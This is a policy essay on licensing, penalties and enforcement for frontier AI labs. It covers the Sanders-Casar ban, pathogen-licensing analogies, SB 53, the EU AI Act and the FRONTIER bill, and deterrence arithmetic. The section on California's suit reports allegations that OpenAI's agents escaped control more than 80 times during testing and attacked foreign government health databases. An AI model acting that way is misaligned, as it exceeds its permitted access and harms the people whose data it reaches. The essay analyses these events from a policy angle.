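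*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

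Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would ban superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, inside a company or outside it. The ban would cover the internal research that release rules miss, and the investors who pay for it.

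One precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research, so Reason concludes that the ban would outlaw systems the leading labs already have. The threshold is also hard to apply. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research, and lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. A ban on possession could also affect safety researchers who study these traits, unless the department authorised their work.

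In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees with much of the bill's purpose but objects that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. He accepts that a pause of several years might be necessary, and in 2023 he urged the Senate to create an AI agency. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. A shorter bill would still need to define that term, which Reason points out the current bill uses once without defining.

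### What pathogen licensing depends on

The American registration rules for dangerous pathogens amount to a licence. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a lab needs government approval to hold any of several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. Officials inspect the lab, the FBI screens the people who will have access, and the lab keeps an inventory. The lab must get permission before transferring an agent to another lab, and must report any theft, loss or release. Its registration lasts at most three years.

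The programme applies to a list of physical things, so a lab can tell beforehand whether it needs approval, and an inspector can check the contents of its freezers against its inventory. Frontier AI has no such list, because people learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. Listing advanced chips instead would be a poor substitute, because they also have many harmless uses. Officials can approve a shipment of anthrax in advance, but this would be harder with a model's weights, because an employee can copy them in a file transfer that no outsider sees.

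Officials also need to be able to withdraw permission before a disaster happens. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended this research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection. The suspension shows that a lab could lose its permission for breaking the rules. But a watchdog group had uncovered the infection through a public records request, so even this programme relied partly on outsiders to detect violations.

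Approval also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice a technical mistake. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site, sent out live anthrax for about a decade because staff believed they had killed the spores, but their method didn't work reliably. An AI regulator could similarly approve a lab's monitoring that worked only on the tests inspectors saw.

AI regulators could usefully copy another feature of the programme. An approved lab can do routine work without further permission, but it needs separate approval for a few restricted experiments, such as making certain pathogens resistant to the drugs doctors use against them. An AI licence could likewise cover ordinary research and require separate approval for a few specified actions. These might include testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off and a route to the internet, or letting a model start large training runs without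 a person's approval. Such actions are easier to define than "research" or "superintelligence" because they describe what a lab allows a model to do.

### Who has to prove what

A licence helps most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers can't tell whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. Under a disclosure rule, the lab reports the uncertainty and releases the model. Under the FRONTIER bill's emergency power, the Secretary has to show adequate evidence of danger and may not have it. Under a licence, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and hasn't done so. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so the burden of proof could decide many cases.

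The same rule would delay harmless models whose developers couldn't prove them safe. Anderljung and colleagues weigh the danger of overregulation against that of moving too slowly. A licence makes most sense for decisions that can't be undone if they prove mistaken, such as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

A licence also lets officials set conditions, such as better security, and suspend the licence if a developer breaks them. Officials would not have to prove that a catastrophe was near. The threat of suspension is weaker against a company whose models millions of people depend on, because officials might never dare to shut it down. They could more plausibly suspend one training run or one kind of experiment.

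### Large firms, expertise and flight abroad

Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Lehane wants requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs, which would spare most start-ups. But Khan had warned in June that even narrowly targeted rules, like those in OpenAI's blueprint, could act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up tries to reach the frontier.

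The cost of compliance is probably not the main barrier, because training a leading model costs far more. Delay could be worse, since a start-up with a year's cash would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait for permission to begin. Incumbents can also shape the standards. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures with the labs, and whoever defines those measures largely decides which models count as dangerous.

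The same dependence makes expertise a serious problem. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan considers running tests comparatively cheap and thinks the shortage of experts, whom the labs can pay more, is the bigger constraint. Aviation shows the risk of a regulator relying on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Licensing verifiers reduces the number of experts the government needs, but it still needs enough to recognise a bad verifier.

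Developers might also move abroad to avoid licensing. A release licence can apply to anyone who sells in the United States, so moving doesn't help a company that still wants American customers. A training licence is easier to avoid, since a lab could train its model in another country and keep it for internal use. Moving is still hard, because a frontier lab needs huge clusters, electricity and staff willing to relocate. Export controls on chips could make it harder, and Sanders and Casar propose both these controls and international agreements. Licensing would therefore work best if several countries with large clusters adopted similar rules.

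### Would a licence restrict free speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't require Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court withdrew the opinion so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, but other courts have also treated source code as speech.

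A developer could make a similar argument about publishing a model's weights. The analogy to source code is imperfect, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, while nobody can read billions of numbers. A research paper explaining a new training method is much more clearly speech. A licence to run a training job on 100,000 chips regulates something closer to an industrial process, and a rule about security or an agent's internet access is even easier to defend.

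The FRONTIER bill's provisional orders could face a constitutional challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Under the bill, a lab could have to wait up to 45 days for a final order before a court reviewed the evidence, and the lab would then have to bring the case itself. If a court treated publishing weights as speech, that delay might be unconstitutional. The bill preserves constitutional claims, so a lab could raise the argument at once. Congress could reduce the risk by adding quick court review for orders that block publication, without changing the rules for training and internal use.

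## Penalties and what regulators have done so far

A regulator that can't withhold a licence has to act against a company afterwards, usually with a fine, a court order or a lawsuit. The fines in the American state laws are small compared with the revenue of the companies they cover. By early December 2026, no authority in the United States or the European Union had announced a fine under a law on frontier AI.

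### What each law allows

The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), part of the California Business and Professions Code, penalizes a developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

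The fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have some reporting duties too, but the section sets no fine for breaking them.

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum fine at $10 million. San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people amounts to $20,000 a life. The calculation shows how little the fine has to do with the size of the harm, but it is a little unfair because SB 53 doesn't fine companies for causing a disaster. A company that followed its framework and reported the deaths on time could owe the state nothing under this law, though the victims' families could still sue it under ordinary law.

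New York similarly cut its maximum fines. The bill its legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, while the final RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither New York nor Illinois can have fined anyone under these laws yet, since they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, and one with no revenue could still face up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect answers to a formal request for information or refusing access for an evaluation, and it can order a provider to restrict or recall a model.

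Under the U.S. House text of the federal FRONTIER bill, a developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost the developer $30 million. Very large developers would face fines on the same scale for failing to hire a licensed assessor or refusing it access, but the bill lists no fine for getting a bad assessment.

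A large developer that operates without registering would be fined $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Such a developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the fine would add at most about 1% to its average annual spending. A prosecutor might seek the $1 million daily fine instead, because the registration duty is in the same section of the bill. The developer would answer that Congress set a specific fine for this violation and meant it to replace the general one.

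The heaviest penalties, up to $10 million a day, are for disobeying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term matters because an executive would have to serve it personally, whereas shareholders pay a company's fines.

| Law | Largest fine | Who can bring a case | Fines announced by early December 2026 |
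|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general | None; not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for not registering; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | US attorney general; for most violations, also state attorneys general who opt in | Not law |

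### Does a $1 million fine deter anyone?

In the simplest model of deterrence, breaking a rule pays if

G > p × F

where G is what the company gains, p is the chance that it ends up paying, and F is the fine. SB 53's heavier duties begin at revenue of $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected cost is $100,000.

Suppose a company could save $300,000 in staff time by skipping an assessment it promised in its framework. With a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine, the expected cost of skipping it is $100,000, less than the company would save. Legislators could raise that expected cost to $500,000 by increasing the fine to $5 million, or by keeping the fine at $1 million and raising the chance of paying it to 50%.

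That chance depends on three things all happening. Say there is a 50% chance that evidence of the violation comes out, a 50% chance that the state can then show that the law covers the model, and a 40% chance that the attorney general then sues and wins. The combined chance is 10%. If reliable compute records let the state prove coverage every time, it would rise to 20%, which has the same effect as doubling the fine.

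Better detection has another advantage, because a company that gets caught rarely loses only the fine. Suppose it would also lose $50 million in contracts. Doubling the fine to $2 million adds $100,000 to the expected cost. Doubling the chance of getting caught, from 10% to 20%, adds $5.1 million, because it also doubles the chance of losing the contracts.

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that evidence concerns individuals rather than companies with legal departments, so it is only a rough guide to how AI companies would respond to penalties.

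But a fine that is far too low won't deter even a company that is certain to pay it. If a safety test would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company $20 million in sales, a $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that loss. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, which could outweigh it, since even a one-in-ten chance of paying that much has an expected cost of €60 million. Both fines are maximums, and a court or regulator would often impose less.

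A very low fine may even backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy. A lab might likewise treat $1 million as the price of skipping a step. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, however, told San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message to companies that think in transactions.

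The calculation leaves out other deterrents. A court order to stop an experiment could cost a lab more than any of these fines, people the company harmed could sue, and bad publicity can drive away customers and staff. But a lab that believes it is about to build the most valuable technology in history may put G so high that no fine would deter it, and then only the power to stop the work would have much effect.

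### California's case against OpenAI

The most serious enforcement action so far doesn't depend on SB 53's fines. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach by September 2026, and his department subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

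The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The state still has to prove these allegations.

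OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. In September, Bonta had said that the department was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*), but the suit names only OpenAI.

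OpenAI may face larger penalties under the older laws than under SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of 80 incidents counted once, the maximum would be $200,000. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people, and a court can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on more than 100,000 deceptive communications. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

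The nuisance claim is less predictable. Governments usually bring such claims over harm to the public at large, such as pollution, and OpenAI can argue that the known victims were a few particular companies and websites. If the claim succeeded, a court could order OpenAI to remove the danger. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint for nuisance in 2000 and did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. A case that took that long would give a lab very little guidance on what it may do with next year's models.

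The investigation has also shown how hard it is to get information out of a company, even for a state with subpoena power. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. A judge may have to decide which account is fairer, but the state went to court without the full record.

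California has more leverage over OpenAI than over other labs. OpenAI began as a charity, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities. KQED reports that OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with him. No similar agreement covers Google or Meta.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, that rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had released it without them. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 punishes.

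OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one couldn't. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Enforcing a company's own framework gives the company a reason to promise little and to write vaguely, because vague wording is easier to defend. A court could discourage vagueness by interpreting ambiguous wording against the company, as courts often do with the party that drafted a contract. The attorney general hasn't announced a case over the release, so no court has had the chance to do this.

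At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

### Europe and the other states

The European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main known step since then has been the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. If these were formal requests under the Act, an incomplete or misleading answer could itself lead to a fine. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

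Four months is a short time to judge an enforcement body. Before the Commission fines a company, it must let the company see its preliminary findings and respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU competition cases, which follow a similar procedure, often take years.

China has acted more often, but against products. In 2025 its internet regulator said that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. These cases involved services and content that reached the public, so they offer little evidence of what would happen to a lab that broke the ethics review rules in private.

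Several other American states have turned to their existing consumer protection laws. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a letter from 15 states on 3 August about the Hugging Face breach. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena. Alabama is examining whether OpenAI broke the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach* (State AG Report).

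Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) describes a ten-count complaint seeking up to $10,000 per violation. That case concerns a released product, so it would do little to expose research inside the lab. The attorneys general of Alabama, Florida and Iowa are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, which suggests that enforcement against AI labs has support in both parties.

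### Who can bring a case

Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under ordinary law over the damage to its own systems, but it can't enforce the state's reporting rules. The Midas Project could make its accusation but had to rely on others to act on it.

Companies have a fair argument against letting private parties sue. Lawyers could look for small deviations from every published framework, and labs would respond by publishing as little as possible. But if only one office can enforce a law, enforcement depends on that office's budget and politics. One compromise would be to let outsiders file formal complaints that the attorney general must answer within a fixed time. The EU AI Act partly does this by letting companies that build on a general-purpose model lodge a complaint with the AI Office about the model's provider.

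The FRONTIER bill would spread enforcement power more widely, but only among governments. The Under Secretary for AI Security couldn't impose a fine and would need the US attorney general to sue. State attorneys general could also sue if they had opted in to receive reports. But they couldn't start a case over violations the US attorney general was already pursuing, and any state case already under way over those violations would have to pause. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. The states could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision.

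Enforcement also takes people who understand the evidence. California's complaint against one company lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. To prove that a lab broke its framework, the state would also need technical experts, who are already scarce among auditors. New York's law deals with this partly by creating an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That gives the office experienced regulators, but not necessarily people who know how to test a model.

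### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so the task force has to persuade judges that they conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution.

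In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission tried another route, publishing an inquiry that suggested it might use its own powers to override state AI laws. Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). It is hard to see how training a model in a private data centre falls within the commission's authority over communications.

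Companies can bring constitutional challenges themselves. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law that makes developers disclose their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a filing quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be weaker against SB 53, because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

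The FRONTIER bill is the most direct threat to state enforcement, because Congress can override state law and an agency or a president can't. However, it would leave states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. California's suit rests on laws of that kind, so most of it would probably survive even if SB 53 didn't. OpenAI might still object to a court order to report future incidents or hire an outside monitor, because that might count as a new state duty on reporting or auditing. An order to fix its test environment would fall outside the subjects the bill reserves.

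### Powers the federal government already has

Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER bill, but federal officials have other powers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that without a new statute they couldn't build a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models, but that several older laws would let them build parts of one.

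The Defense Production Act is the most promising. Section 705, apparently the basis for President Biden's 2023 reporting scheme, would let another president order a similar one. According to the memorandum, the main legal objections to this are weak, but officials had mostly used the section for one-off surveys, not permanent reporting. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and the version in force when the memorandum appeared ran only until September 2025.

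Under another part of the act, the government could in theory give scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions, which would work much like a licence. The memorandum calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and no president has used the power to allocate goods in this way since the Cold War. Section 708, a more modest provision, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over agreements that the president has approved. Labs could use it to agree on common safety standards, or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs.

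Export controls can affect research inside a lab because showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export. If the Commerce Department put a model's weights on its control list, a lab might need a licence before some of its own staff could work with them. But the rules generally exempt anything openly published, so they would restrict a lab that kept a dangerous model's weights secret and exempt one that took the greater risk of letting anybody download them.

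The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about safety. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012. A similar order could make a lab's safety promises enforceable for years, but it wouldn't help with a lab that has no customers and makes no promises.

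### Developers abroad and the Manchester Compact

Regulators may be unable to collect a fine from a foreign developer that gives its model away, because the developer may have no assets in their country to seize. The EU partly addresses this by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union before they place a general-purpose model on the market, so that regulators have somebody to contact. Regulators can also order the provider to withdraw the model. Neither measure would affect research that never leaves the developer's own country.

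Britain has proposed common international rules for AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

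The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China and the European Union. But it works by consensus, so any member could block or weaken the text, and its agreements aren't legally binding, so the compact couldn't fine a lab. It could give governments a shared list of duties to write into their own laws. If they did, a developer that left one country to avoid reporting incidents would face the same duty in the next. For now, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain is asking other countries to agree to rules it hasn't yet put into its own law.
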